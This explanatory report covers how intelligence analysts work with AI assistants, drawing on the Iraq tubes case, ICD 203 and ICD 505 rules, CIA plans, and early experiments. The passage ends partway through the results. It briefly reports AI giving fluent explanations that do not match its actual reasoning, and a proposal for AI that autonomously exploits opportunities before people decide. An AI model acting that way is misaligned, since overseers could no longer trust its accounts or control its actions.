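# Training Intelligence Analysts to Work Continuously with AI

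## What do intelligence analysts do, and what does teaming with a machine mean?

Intelligence analysts turn information about foreign governments, armed groups and other subjects of concern into judgements that officials can act on. Some specialise in one kind of material, such as satellite images or intercepted communications. All-source analysts combine every available kind of reporting, secret and public, into a written judgement. Intelligence agencies are now building AI assistants into the software these analysts use to read reports, test explanations and write. Many of these assistants run on large language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions, summarise and draft. Some are AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting.

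In human-machine teaming, a person and an AI system share a task, pass it back and forth and adjust to each other. Two important questions for intelligence are whether teaming makes judgements more accurate and how often analysts accept incorrect machine output. Few researchers have tested either with working analysts, so much of the evidence comes from forecasting, medicine and other expert work. How well that evidence applies to intelligence depends on what analysts do.

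### From a policymaker's question to an answer

US agencies describe their work as a cycle. The CIA's briefing *The intelligence cycle* lists five steps: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. An example from before the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows what an analyst does at each step. The agencies had to work out why Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The tubes could serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb, or as the bodies of small rockets. A presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) later reconstructed the episode in its *Case Study* of Iraq.

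Direction starts with what the policymaker wants to know, here whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Analysts break this broad question into narrower ones that evidence could settle, such as what the tubes were for. The National Academies' *The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (2019) describes this as a foundational task: analysts keep a running list of questions about their assigned subject, and those who ask the wrong ones are likely to miss important developments.

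Other officers collect the information by running informants, intercepting communications and photographing sites from above. The analyst tells them which missing facts would narrow the question most. For the tubes, those facts were their exact dimensions and the specifications of the rockets Iraq already had.

During processing, translators and technical specialists turn raw material into readable reports. Analysts receive far more of these than anyone can read, so they filter them, often by title or subject line. The National Academies point out that filtering this way fails when the sender has described a report's content incorrectly.

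Analysis means deciding how far to believe each report, comparing it with others and fitting it into a working theory of the subject. Analysts who cover related subjects then review the draft. For the tubes, this required people who knew centrifuges and people who knew rockets, and the process failed. The two main rocket analysts at the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Defense Department's authority on conventional weapons, said that they did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own 81-millimetre rocket. The Department of Energy had published those dimensions, which matched the tubes exactly, in August 2001.

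During dissemination, editors review the draft before it reaches the policymaker. An item for the President's Daily Brief, the president's morning intelligence report, goes through the analyst's supervisor, the head of the office, a chief editor and a senior reviewer. They catch errors in reasoning as well as style, and the analyst has to defend the judgement against edits that would change its meaning. The policymaker's follow-up questions start the next round of work.

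In practice, analysts return to earlier steps in the diagram, repeat some and, under time pressure, skip others. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a July 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief, argues that collection and analysis were never truly separate, because deciding which source to credit is already a judgement. It also argues that AI should replace the cycle with a continuously updated record of judgements. Its authors are building a team on that plan and acknowledge that they have yet to test it against a long track record. The five steps are still useful for identifying where a machine enters the work, which matters because summarising reports and drafting a judgement carry different risks.

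### Why the work is hard to score

Intelligence analysts work with less evidence than weather forecasters, and an adversary or a dishonest source may have planted some of it. Analysts may also never learn whether they were right, while a forecaster knows by the next day whether it rained. Virtually all the US reporting on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who made it up. Repetition made the problem worse because, as the WMD Commission noted, daily reports on one topic look like confirmation even when they all have the same origin.

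Some questions have an answer that somebody is hiding, such as the purpose of the tubes, which the agencies learned only when inspectors searched Iraq after the invasion. Others concern decisions that a foreign leader has not yet made, so there is no answer for a collector to steal. Warnings can also be hard to check afterward, because if officials act on one and the attack never comes, nobody can say for certain that the analyst was right.

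Probability adds a further difficulty. Suppose an analyst gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it does not happen. The analyst may still have judged well, since three in ten such events should fail to occur. Only a large set of judgements can reveal calibration, the match between stated probability and how often one is right. That requires analysts to state probabilities in a form that somebody can later check. US analysts have a standard scale for this purpose in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies. The scale in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current form of the directive, offers two sets of words for the same seven bands:

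| Probability | First set of words | Second set of words |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts use the scale less consistently than the rule suggests. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it. The contributor takes "quite unlikely" to mean less than 30 per cent of the time, which overlaps three of the official bands.

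Analysts also state their confidence in an estimate, which is separate from the probability of the event. Confidence depends on how much source material there is, how good it is, and how well the analyst understands the topic. For example, an analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

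Likelihood and confidence are still hard to keep apart. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, gives an invented example. An analyst can sensibly call an invasion probable with moderate confidence, but calling it almost certain with low confidence makes no sense, because near-certainty requires strong grounds. The paper found that agencies disagreed on what the confidence levels mean and that most products appeared to default to "moderate".

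### The Iraq estimate and the nine standards

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and was again making chemical ones. In its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the WMD Commission said the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. It found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements.

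Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991, so analysts reasonably began from the hypothesis that it was hiding one again. According to the WMD Commission, the hypothesis hardened over time into a presumption. Analysts came to want proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, they read the statement as a cover story and counted it as support for centrifuges, so almost no fact could have counted against their theory.

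The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the failed estimate led Congress to legislate in 2004 for standards of analysis and for regular review of finished products against them. ODNI issued the first version of ICD 203 in 2007. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources. It also requires every product to meet nine standards of analytic tradecraft, the methods by which analysts reach, source and express judgements. In plain words, the analyst must:

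1. describe how good the sources are, and why;
2. express uncertainty and explain what causes it;
3. keep reported information apart from assumptions and judgements;
4. assess other plausible explanations and outcomes;
5. address what matters to the reader, including the implications;
6. argue clearly and logically, with the main message first;
7. explain how the judgement differs from earlier ones, or why it has not changed;
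8. make the most accurate judgement possible, without dodging hard calls for fear of being wrong;
9. use graphics where they make the message clearer.

The first four address the faults of the Iraq estimate almost point by point. Only the eighth is directly about being right. A reviewer can check the rest by reading the document, but a carefully sourced, well-argued paper can still reach a false conclusion. This matters once a language model helps with the drafting, because the model can easily produce polished prose from which a reviewer learns little about the reasoning.

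The agencies enforce the standards. Analysts must train on them every year. In February 2026 the CIA announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products on the grounds that they fell short of standards for tradecraft and political independence (CIA, 2026).

### Weighing rival explanations

To meet the fourth standard, many analysts learn structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to expose and check their reasoning. Perhaps the best known is the *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which comes from Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer who devoted a chapter to it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer observed that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, look for support and stop when they find it. They overlook that the same evidence may fit other answers equally well.

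His procedure begins with a list of all reasonable hypotheses, preferably from a group with different backgrounds, and a list of the significant evidence, including the analyst's own assumptions. The analyst then draws a matrix and works along each row, asking whether that one item is consistent with each hypothesis. With evidence that the WMD Commission later set out, a small matrix for the tubes might look like this:

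| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq hid a nuclear programme before 1991 | consistent | consistent |
| The tubes are of high-strength 7075-T6 aluminium | consistent | consistent |
| Iraq says the tubes are for rockets | consistent, if a cover story | consistent |
| The dimensions match Iraq's existing 81 mm rocket | inconsistent | consistent |
| A laboratory finds that the tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly | weakly inconsistent | consistent |
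| The required precision is unusual for either use | weakly inconsistent | weakly inconsistent |

The first three rows fit both explanations, so they lack what Heuer calls diagnosticity, the ability to help an analyst choose between explanations. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill, but not which illness it is. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency took the alloy, for example, as a sign of nuclear use, but manufacturers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had used the same metal in rockets.

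After removing those rows, the analyst reads down the columns and looks for the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which here is rockets. Counting the evidence in favour would be misleading, because almost any reasonable explanation is compatible with many facts.

Heuer also allowed a numerical version, in which each cell holds the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Suppose an exact match of dimensions has a 90 per cent chance if the tubes are for rockets and a 5 per cent chance if they are for centrifuges. The match is 18 times as likely if the tubes are for rockets. By Bayes' rule, an analyst who began at 80 per cent for centrifuges, or odds of four to one, should divide those odds by 18, which gives a probability of about 18 per cent. On the official scale, the centrifuge explanation moves from "likely" or "very likely" to "very unlikely". The inputs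 are invented, but the example shows how one diagnostic fact can outweigh many compatible ones.

The remaining steps test the conclusion and report it. The analyst identifies and rechecks the items the conclusion depends on, tells the reader how likely each explanation is, and names future events that would change the assessment. For the tubes, the item to recheck was the match with the rocket. In 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket from which Iraq had probably copied its own. The agency declined in early September because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

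An order for 84-millimetre tubes, too wide for an 81-millimetre rocket, would have been a sensible warning sign that the tubes were not for such rockets. The agencies had reported that a supplier received an inquiry about tubes that size, but post-war investigators found no clear indication that Iraq was behind it.

The matrix cannot supply a fact that none of its users know, and the rocket analysts did not know the decisive one. Its scores are also judgements. Heuer promised a sound process and better odds of a right answer, but did not guarantee one. Researchers have since run trials to test whether the method improves accuracy.

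### Tool, assistant or teammate

Software could help with that missing fact as a tool, an assistant or a teammate, depending on how the person and the machine divide the work. A tool performs an operation on command, as when an analyst types "81 mm rocket" into a search engine and gets a list. An assistant takes a whole request, such as a summary of everything the Energy Department has published on Iraqi rockets, and returns the result, but the person starts every exchange and decides what happens next. A teammate shares the task over time. It might monitor incoming reports for weeks, point out without being asked that the published dimensions are relevant to a colleague's draft, and revise its work when the analyst objects.

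Researchers define human-AI teams differently. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted the teams in 53 experimental papers into five types. The term covered both a person and a face-recognition system controlling entry to a building, and two people and an AI flying a photographic reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli regard dependence on each other's actions, and work that continues beyond one interaction, as features that separate a team from the use of a tool. They doubt that findings transfer freely between the types. That doubt applies with some force to intelligence, because nearly half of the literature they reviewed concerns the assistant type, in which one person gives orders to one machine.

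Longer studies in real workplaces are only starting to appear. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that Google developers placed in the chats and documents of over 20 teams at a large technology company. Over five months it produced more than 11,000 responses, some unprompted. In interviews with 17 users, the researchers found that the agent had trouble with each team's unwritten habits, and that people thought it should earn autonomy gradually. The sample is small, some of the researchers built the agent, and none of the teams did intelligence work. But an analytic office also has unwritten habits, such as showing a draft to a particular colleague before it goes to an editor.

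Engineers usually set three requirements for a machine teammate. It should be observable, so that people can see what it is doing and on what material; predictable, so that they can anticipate what it will do next; and directable, so that they can redirect or stop it. *How to make automated systems team players* (2002) named observability and directability as qualities to design in from the start, and MITRE's *Human Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* covers all three.

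For an analyst, observability is the most demanding of these. The first tradecraft standard requires analysts to describe the sources behind a judgement, so a machine's summary is of little use unless they can trace each sentence to a report. Asking the system to explain itself is a poor substitute, because a language model can give a fluent account of its reasoning that does not describe how it reached the answer. The practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief leave judgement to humans for this reason.

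Researchers and designers disagree about whether a machine should behave like a human colleague at all. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, wants designers to stop treating AI as an intelligent teammate and build what he calls supertools, powerful appliances under human control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) summarises his argument that the teammate metaphor blurs responsibility and encourages designers to imitate human sociability, at the risk of too much or too little deference to the machine. Designers of team agents, by contrast, hope that a sociable manner will encourage people to use the agents more fully. The developers of the agent at the technology company gave it a friendly persona for that purpose. Qadri and colleagues use the word "teammate" without implying that the system is a person.

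Shneiderman has the stronger case for intelligence work. A named analyst has to defend the judgement to editors and policymakers, and no software can take over that duty. A system can meet all three engineering requirements without making small talk or having a first name. But his case is more an argument against giving the system a persona than against sharing work with it, and an analyst might still benefit from a system that raises a point nobody asked about.

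### Reliance and its errors

Reliance means acting on a machine's output, whereas trust is an attitude towards the machine. An analyst short of time may use a summary without trusting the system that wrote it. Overreliance is accepting machine output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence and to stop looking for errors.

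Suppose an assistant had told an analyst in 2002 that the tubes were for centrifuges. Accepting that answer would have been overreliance. If the assistant had answered "rockets" and the analyst had dismissed it because Iraq was known for deception, that would have been underreliance. Automation bias would have affected the search for evidence if the analyst had taken the first answer and never asked for the rocket's specifications. The CIA closed off that inquiry without any machine because it was confident in its own conclusion, and an assistant that agreed with the prevailing view could have made the same mistake easier to make.

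In live work, nobody can tell whether an analyst who accepted a machine's answer was overrelying on it until the truth is known, and for many intelligence questions that happens late or never. Researchers therefore measure overreliance mostly on tasks whose answers they already know.

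## How is AI entering analysts' daily work, and under what rules?

Proposals to give analysts machine teammates are older than today's chatbots. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) described a "human–machine ecosystem" for intelligence, in which analysts would work alongside AI agents that monitor data, suggest explanations and draft reports. The survey said that suitable agents might not exist yet but were coming, and called them semiautonomous because people would still make the critical decisions.

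### The 2019 proposal

The committee went through five parts of an analyst's job and set out what the machine would add to each:

| Part of the job | What analysts do unaided | What the machine would add |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a list of questions | Keep and revise their own lists | Search all analysts' lists for common themes and suggest questions |
| Staying current | Set up their own searches and filter the results | Learn from those searches, recommend material and alert two analysts whose inquiries overlap |
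| Analysing | Look for patterns, with time for only a few questions | Help to form hypotheses, then search all available data for evidence for and against the leading ones |
| Reporting | Draft the report, cite its sources and defend it | Draft the report once the analyst has chosen a working hypothesis |
| Building expertise | Study new theories and methods when time permits | Follow new theories and flag information that fits none of them |

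Two of these functions are directly relevant to the failure over Iraq's aluminium tubes. A search for conflicting evidence might have found the rocket dimensions the Energy Department had published, and an alert might have put the department's specialists in touch with the Army's rocket analysts. Both functions depend on software that can work across the restricted networks where agencies keep their reports, an ability the committee counted among the main benefits of the idea.

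The committee left several design questions to future research, including whether the machine should offer its findings before, during or after the analyst's own first decision. It expected the order to change the outcome but did not know which order was best.

Another question was how much the machine should show analysts. They often look for rare events, for which even a good detector raises many more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 10 reports in 100,000 bear on a planned attack, and a filter catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The analyst receives about 1,009 alerts, of which nine matter. A stricter filter would send fewer alerts but might lose some of the nine. The committee also wondered whether a filter should loosen its criteria when an analyst keeps dismissing its alerts, in the hope of sending something useful. In this hypothetical example, that would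 add false alarms and make the nine reports harder to find.

Alerts also interrupt people. Studies of office workers suggest that interruptions do the most harm when the task is complex, when they do not come at a natural break and when they require switching to different work. Weighing rival explanations of a weapons programme is complex work with few natural breaks. The committee tentatively suggested sending urgent warnings at once and scheduling other alerts.

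### The CIA's plans and the tools it uses

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within "the next couple of years", according to Cointelegraph's *CIA to integrate AI ‘co-workers’ to process intelligence, catch spies*. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that the software will draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, help sort incoming material and flag trends for people to examine. Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026) reports that it will also test conclusions.

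Ellis said that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". In the 2019 proposal, the analyst chose a working hypothesis and the machine then wrote it up. But if an AI coworker at the CIA is the first to propose a key judgement, which is a main conclusion of an assessment, it will have done some of the thinking, and the analyst will be reviewing a conclusion instead of forming one.

Ellis also said that humans would make the key decisions. Press accounts of the speech do not specify which decisions he meant or who would approve a draft written by an AI coworker. Supervisors and editors already review finished analysis, and nothing in his reported remarks suggests that they would stop. He predicted that within a decade the agency would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and officers would manage teams of AI agents. This forecast comes from an official who wants the technology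 adopted, and he gave much less detail about it than about the plan for AI coworkers.

Some of what Ellis described had already happened. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and it had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Neither fact shows much about analysts' daily work. The project count does not show how many analysts use the results, and the accounts of the speech do not give the report's subject or how much a person changed it. The report may not have been a finished assessment, because "intelligence report" can also mean a write-up of collected information.

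More is publicly known about two tools that analysts already have. OSIRIS, built by the CIA's open-source branch and shared widely among US agencies, uses a large language model to summarise huge amounts of published material and answers questions through a chatbot. Ewbank (2024), in a paper for the Aspen Institute, stressed that OSIRIS only helps specialists make sense of the material and does not produce analytic products. The other tool is a chatbot that lets analysts question simulated foreign presidents and prime ministers. In GZERO Media's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*, the CIA's chief technology officer presents it as an example of rapid deployment. Analysts may get useful ideas from it, but a simulated leader's answer is a hypothesis about the real leader and cannot count as evidence.

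Both tools are assistants, meaning the analyst starts the exchange. The planned AI coworkers would be built into the software where analysts write, so they would contribute to far more of the analysts' sentences.

Since Ellis spoke, the CIA has described a reorganisation meant to speed up adoption. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said the Directorate of Digital Innovation had become a Directorate of Mission Systems. It has shed offensive cyber and open-source work to concentrate on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. The agency is also standardising its data and making it easier to find, which matters for analysts because an assistant can only use reports it can retrieve.

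The CIA is buying technology faster too. Acquiring a new technology used to take up to 24 months, and the security assessment took at least another nine. The agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, and Ratcliffe counted nearly 400 in half a year. Faster buying should spare analysts from obsolete tools, but it may also replace a system when they have barely learned where it goes wrong. Ratcliffe promised to take "smart risks" and correct course, and added that only people can decide which path to follow.

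Among other US agencies, the FBI uses AI to identify and prioritise tips from the public, and the National Security Agency has a centre for the security of AI systems, according to McMahon's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). ODNI is aligning systems and policies across the intelligence agencies and with the Defense Department, including joint use of classified commercial cloud services, Defense One (2026) reported. The Defense Department has gone furthest towards letting AI act first. Its revised principles for selecting battle targets envisage AI initiating an action while people monitor it, whereas people now take the first step, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Choosing targets differs from writing assessments, but the change resembles the step from an assistant to a teammate.

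### The proposal for "Emergent Intelligence"

*Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), an essay in the CIA's journal by three strategists with CIA backgrounds, goes well beyond AI coworkers. It proposes replacing the intelligence cycle with collection, analysis and dissemination that run at the same time. Small teams of people and AI systems would do the work and make many decisions without referring them to superiors. The proposal reflects the authors' views, not CIA policy, and they acknowledge that it relies on substantial advances in AI.

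They expect the change to come in three phases:

- **Laying the foundation.** AI automates repetitive tasks and processes large datasets. Officers move from gathering and processing data to supervising the systems and verifying their output.
- **Collaboration.** AI becomes an active partner that combines text, images and other data. Officers guide the hypotheses, question the results and explain them to policymakers.
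- **Strategic architecting.** People and AI plan influence operations together. The AI monitors world events and finds openings to change an adversary's behaviour, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions.

The first phase resembles what the CIA is doing now. The second proposes that AI "synthesize new data to fill gaps", which fits poorly with existing standards. Under ICD 203, analysts must openly state any assumption they use to fill an important gap. Data invented by AI would need the same disclosure, and a reader could easily mistake it for something a source had reported.

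The last phase has drawn the strongest objection. In *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, Russo (2026) argues that it blurs the line between informing a decision and promoting one. He worries that intelligence would become a means of intervention, although ODNI's standards forbid analysts from shaping an assessment for the "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". He does not object to AI that improves sourcing, clarifies uncertainty or tests assumptions.

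In the essay's defence, influencing foreign governments is not new to the CIA. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says* describes how the agency extended its AI strategy to all its core missions, which include covert action at the president's direction as well as objective analysis. An analyst can tell operations officers how a foreign general is likely to react without advocating anything.

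The difficulty comes when one team does both jobs. Suppose a team of officers and AI agents designs a campaign to make a general doubt his government's war plans, and some months later the general delays an attack. If the same team then judges whether the campaign worked, it has a stake in the answer. The essay's proposal makes this worse because teams would continuously assess the outcomes of their own interventions and adapt to them. Russo's objection is therefore strong against the third phase but weak against the first two. An agency could address much of it by giving the assessment to analysts who had no part in the campaign.

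The essay is also unclear about who decides. It reserves final decisions for people but describes AI that "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities" to influence adversaries, which could mean the AI acts before a person has decided.

### What ICD 505 requires of the analyst

The main US rules on AI in intelligence are in ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as ICD 505. Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, and the next administration kept it with technical amendments. Most of it applies to agencies, each of which must appoint a chief AI officer, register its models, audit its systems and ensure its staff have the necessary skills. A much shorter part lists four things for the individual analyst to consider.

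Intelligence personnel remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI. An analyst cannot excuse a false judgement by saying that the assistant wrote it. Analysts must also understand what each system is suitable for and use it only for that. It is less clear how to divide blame among the analyst, the supervisor and the office that supplied a faulty tool. ICD 505 leaves agencies to set up their own processes for deciding who is accountable for wrong output.

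**The power to refuse.** People must be able to review and challenge a system's recommendations, and to reject or replace them "when appropriate". In practice, this power depends on time and access. An analyst who has an hour for forty machine summaries and cannot open the reports behind them can reject a summary, but has no good grounds for doing so.

The directive requires agencies to tell anyone who receives intelligence data, including fellow analysts and policymakers, if AI has "produced or substantially influenced" it, for instance by adding a watermark. Agencies may omit the notice for operational reasons, for security, or to protect sources and methods. Without a notice, several AI summaries of one report could look like independent confirmation, as Curveball's reports did. The directive does not define "substantially", so it is unclear whether a tool that tidied the grammar, or suggested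 one of three arguments, would require a notice.

Agencies must keep the link between an AI system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Where relevant, they must also design systems so that analysts can meet ICD 203 and its companion on sourcing, ICD 206. This puts part of the burden on the people who build and buy the tools, because an analyst cannot trace a sentence to a report if the software has discarded the connection.

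Most of ICD 505 does not apply to a free public chatbot that an analyst uses lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as everyone else, but the directive's risk management provisions still do. The directive also exempts trials of a product that an agency is considering buying. An agency may waive some of the minimum safeguards if it reports the waiver within three days.

### Writing one paragraph with an assistant

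An imaginary case shows how much work these rules involve. Suppose an analyst in the autumn of 2002 had a modern assistant and asked it for a paragraph on the aluminium tubes. It might return this draft:

> Iraq is likely seeking the tubes for gas centrifuges. Multiple reports confirm the nuclear link. Baghdad's claim that the tubes are for rockets is a cover story.

The assistant's draft is clear and puts the main message first, as ICD 203 requires. Before using any of it, the analyst needs to know what the assistant may be used for and which reports it can search. If it has no access to the Energy Department's files, the lack of rocket dimensions in the draft is not evidence that they don't exist.

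The analyst then has to trace each statement. "Multiple reports confirm" should lead to a list of documents that the analyst can open. Those documents may all go back to one source, or may show only that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, which is a weaker claim. "Cover story" is a judgement written as though it were a fact. The reported fact is only that Iraq said the tubes were for rockets.

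To deal with alternatives, the analyst asks for evidence against the centrifuge explanation, and the assistant finds the Energy Department's figures. The analyst checks them in the original, rejects the draft and writes a new one:

> The tubes match the dimensions of Iraq's existing 81 mm rocket, and we judge that they are very likely for rockets. They could work in centrifuges, but poorly. We have only moderate confidence in this judgement because we lack the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq probably copied.

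The new paragraph keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences and identifies a missing fact that someone could collect. The analyst can explain to an editor why each sentence is there.

Whether the reader should receive a notice is harder to decide, because the analyst rejected the AI's conclusion but relied on its search to find the deciding fact. A sensible notice would state that AI helped find the sources and that the analyst made the judgement. The policymaker would learn much less from a notice that read only "produced with AI".

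Under ICD 505, if an AI assistant has a reasonable potential to reveal classified material, its output takes the highest classification and strictest handling rules of anything it has been exposed to. Staff may mark the output differently only if established guidance supports it. A paragraph drawn entirely from unclassified reports could therefore be marked top secret at first, and some of the people who need it could not read it.

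All this checking may take longer than writing three sentences without the assistant. Here the assistant helped by finding the report, not by writing the prose, and only because it was asked for evidence on the other side.

### How to cite a machine

Citations should help readers check what AI contributed to a report, in addition to any notice that AI was involved. In December 2024 ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard for citing public information, commercial information and open-source intelligence. Federal News Network reported that the standard covers AI-generated reporting and services, including generative AI and models that sort material into categories. It applies to all-source analysis and specialist open-source reports. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public, and Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT ICD 206-01* says that the new standard contains the first citation requirements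 for AI.

*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, a guide from the software company Babel Street, includes a sample citation for AI-generated text. The citation names the platform and reproduces the prompt, a request for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. Readers can see where the text came from and what the analyst wanted. But the same prompt may produce a different answer later, particularly if the supplier has changed the model, and requesting citations does not guarantee that the articles exist or support the text.

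A citation to a prompt is therefore much weaker than a citation to a document. It records how the analyst worked, but the evidence is in the underlying articles, which the analyst should read and cite directly. If the AI supplied an argument but no facts, there may be no document to cite. The prompt and output are then the only record, so it would make sense to keep both.

The standard also requires analysts to describe a source's credibility and directs agencies to limit the sharing of unevaluated open-source data. It is unclassified, so companies, universities and foreign allies can train people on it. It includes a caveat that some new technologies will not fit its categories. An agent that runs dozens of searches and rewrites its own instructions is a likely example, because it has no single prompt to quote.

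### Who owns the judgement?

ICD 505 assigns responsibility, but reviewers assess finished products against ICD 203. In a 2024 paper written during a fellowship at Harvard, McMahon, a US government analyst, argued that ICD 203 should itself make clear that people are responsible for AI-assisted analysis.

He asked what a generative tool would have to do for an analyst to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards, separating facts from judgements and considering alternatives. It would need to cite its sources, mark exact quotations and keep its descriptions apart from its interpretations. His example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. If the tool summarises this as driving "evasively", it replaces three observations with a conclusion. It may suggest that the suspect was trying to shake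 off surveillance, but it should give the observations first and cite a source for that interpretation.

The tool should also change its answer when new facts arrive. If a later report showed that somebody else had been driving, the tool would have to revise everything it had inferred about the suspect. It would also need to state the assumptions behind each alternative explanation and show why the evidence for that explanation was weaker. McMahon thought AI tools might well be able to do all this, but he worried that even with a capable tool, it would become hard to tell the machine's suggestions from the analyst's own thinking.

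ICD 203 does not mention AI, though McMahon found two passages that might cover it. Analysts must describe their "methodologies", which could include the use of an AI tool, and they must be alert to the influence of existing analytic positions, which could include a machine's. He considered neither passage sufficient. An analyst may not even know that AI processed the material behind a judgement.

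He therefore proposed an addition to the standard on objectivity. Analysts who use generative AI would have to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He deliberately worded the addition to exclude the large volumes of data that software sorts before an analyst sees them. He also wanted a permanent working group on AI and analytic standards, and a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine a failure before it happens. In this exercise, one committee would write scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool during a crisis, and another would work out how the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure.

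ICD 505 came out seven months later and settled the question of accountability in general terms. McMahon's addition would still help by putting the duty to explain a judgement into the standards that reviewers apply. The requirement of independence is harder to enforce. An analyst who has read a persuasive draft may believe that its conclusion is their own, and a reviewer who sees only the finished paper cannot tell whether it is. It would be easier to check whether the analyst had written down a provisional judgement before opening the machine's draft. Neither directive requires this step, so the question of timing that the National Academies raised in 2019 remains open.

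Since 2015, ODNI has amended ICD 203 to strengthen the office that hears analysts' complaints about bias and to require annual training, but the amended text contains nothing on AI. The Federation of American Scientists' public index, *Intelligence Community Directives*, lists ICD 505 and the new citation standard but no replacement for ICD 203. The index is weak evidence that ICD 203 has not been replaced, because it leaves out amendments that ODNI is known to have made.

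Congress may write analytic standards into law instead. In May 2026, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sent the full Senate a bill that would do so, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill would require agency heads to measure how well their staff follow the standards and to use the results to evaluate individuals and plan training. If an analyst passed on an AI's unsupported judgement, the mistake could then appear in their performance review.

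The bill would also have the agencies' chief AI officers study whether to label intelligence that AI has generated or "materially modified", and how to preserve that label from collection to the finished product. ICD 505 already requires a notice, but a watermark on a summary is of little use if it disappears when a colleague pastes two sentences into a new document.

Another provision, on intelligence for lethal targeting, would require the Director of National Intelligence to report whether users learn the date a tool's training data ends, which databases it can search and which tasks it is approved for. The analyst with the draft about the tubes would need the same information.

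## Does AI make analysts more accurate?

The most direct evidence comes from a small German experiment, in which soldiers with an AI assistant answered questions about a chemical attack better than soldiers with a keyword search. However, the soldiers were students, and the researchers marked their answers against those of experts, who could be wrong. Researchers can score forecasts more reliably by comparing them with what happened, but the participants in forecasting trials are mostly students and paid members of the public.

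### Thirty minutes on a gas attack

For *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) built an exercise for 30 soldiers on a master's course in intelligence and security studies. It was based on a dispute over how sarin gas was released in Khan Shaykhun, a Syrian town in an opposition-held area, on 4 April 2017. The gas killed at least 86 people. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said the Syrian air force had dropped it. Syria, Russia and Iran said conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of it.

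Each soldier had to brief a commander on the situation as of 7 April, using 50 news articles. About a third of the articles were about the attack, a third mentioned it in passing, and a third had nothing to do with it. All 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so searching for those words would not separate the relevant articles from the rest. One article came from Der Postillon, a German satirical website.

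The researchers randomly gave some of the soldiers a program called deepCOM, which has three AI functions. It answers questions asked in ordinary language and shows the passages each answer is based on. It also summarises each article in a third to a half of its length, and labels people, places, organisations and times. The other soldiers had the same screen with a keyword search, the opening words of each paragraph instead of summaries, and no labels. The researchers excluded one soldier for technical reasons, leaving 14 with the AI functions and 15 without.

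In the first 25 minutes, the soldiers answered 21 questions in their own words and cited at least one source for each answer. They then had five minutes to rate 19 propositions, such as whether Syria would admit responsibility under international pressure. For each one, they chose a probability from NATO's five-point scale and stated high, moderate or low confidence. Seven experienced military analysts supplied the answer key by doing the same exercise with keyword search and no time limit. They took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes.

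The average scores on the first part were:
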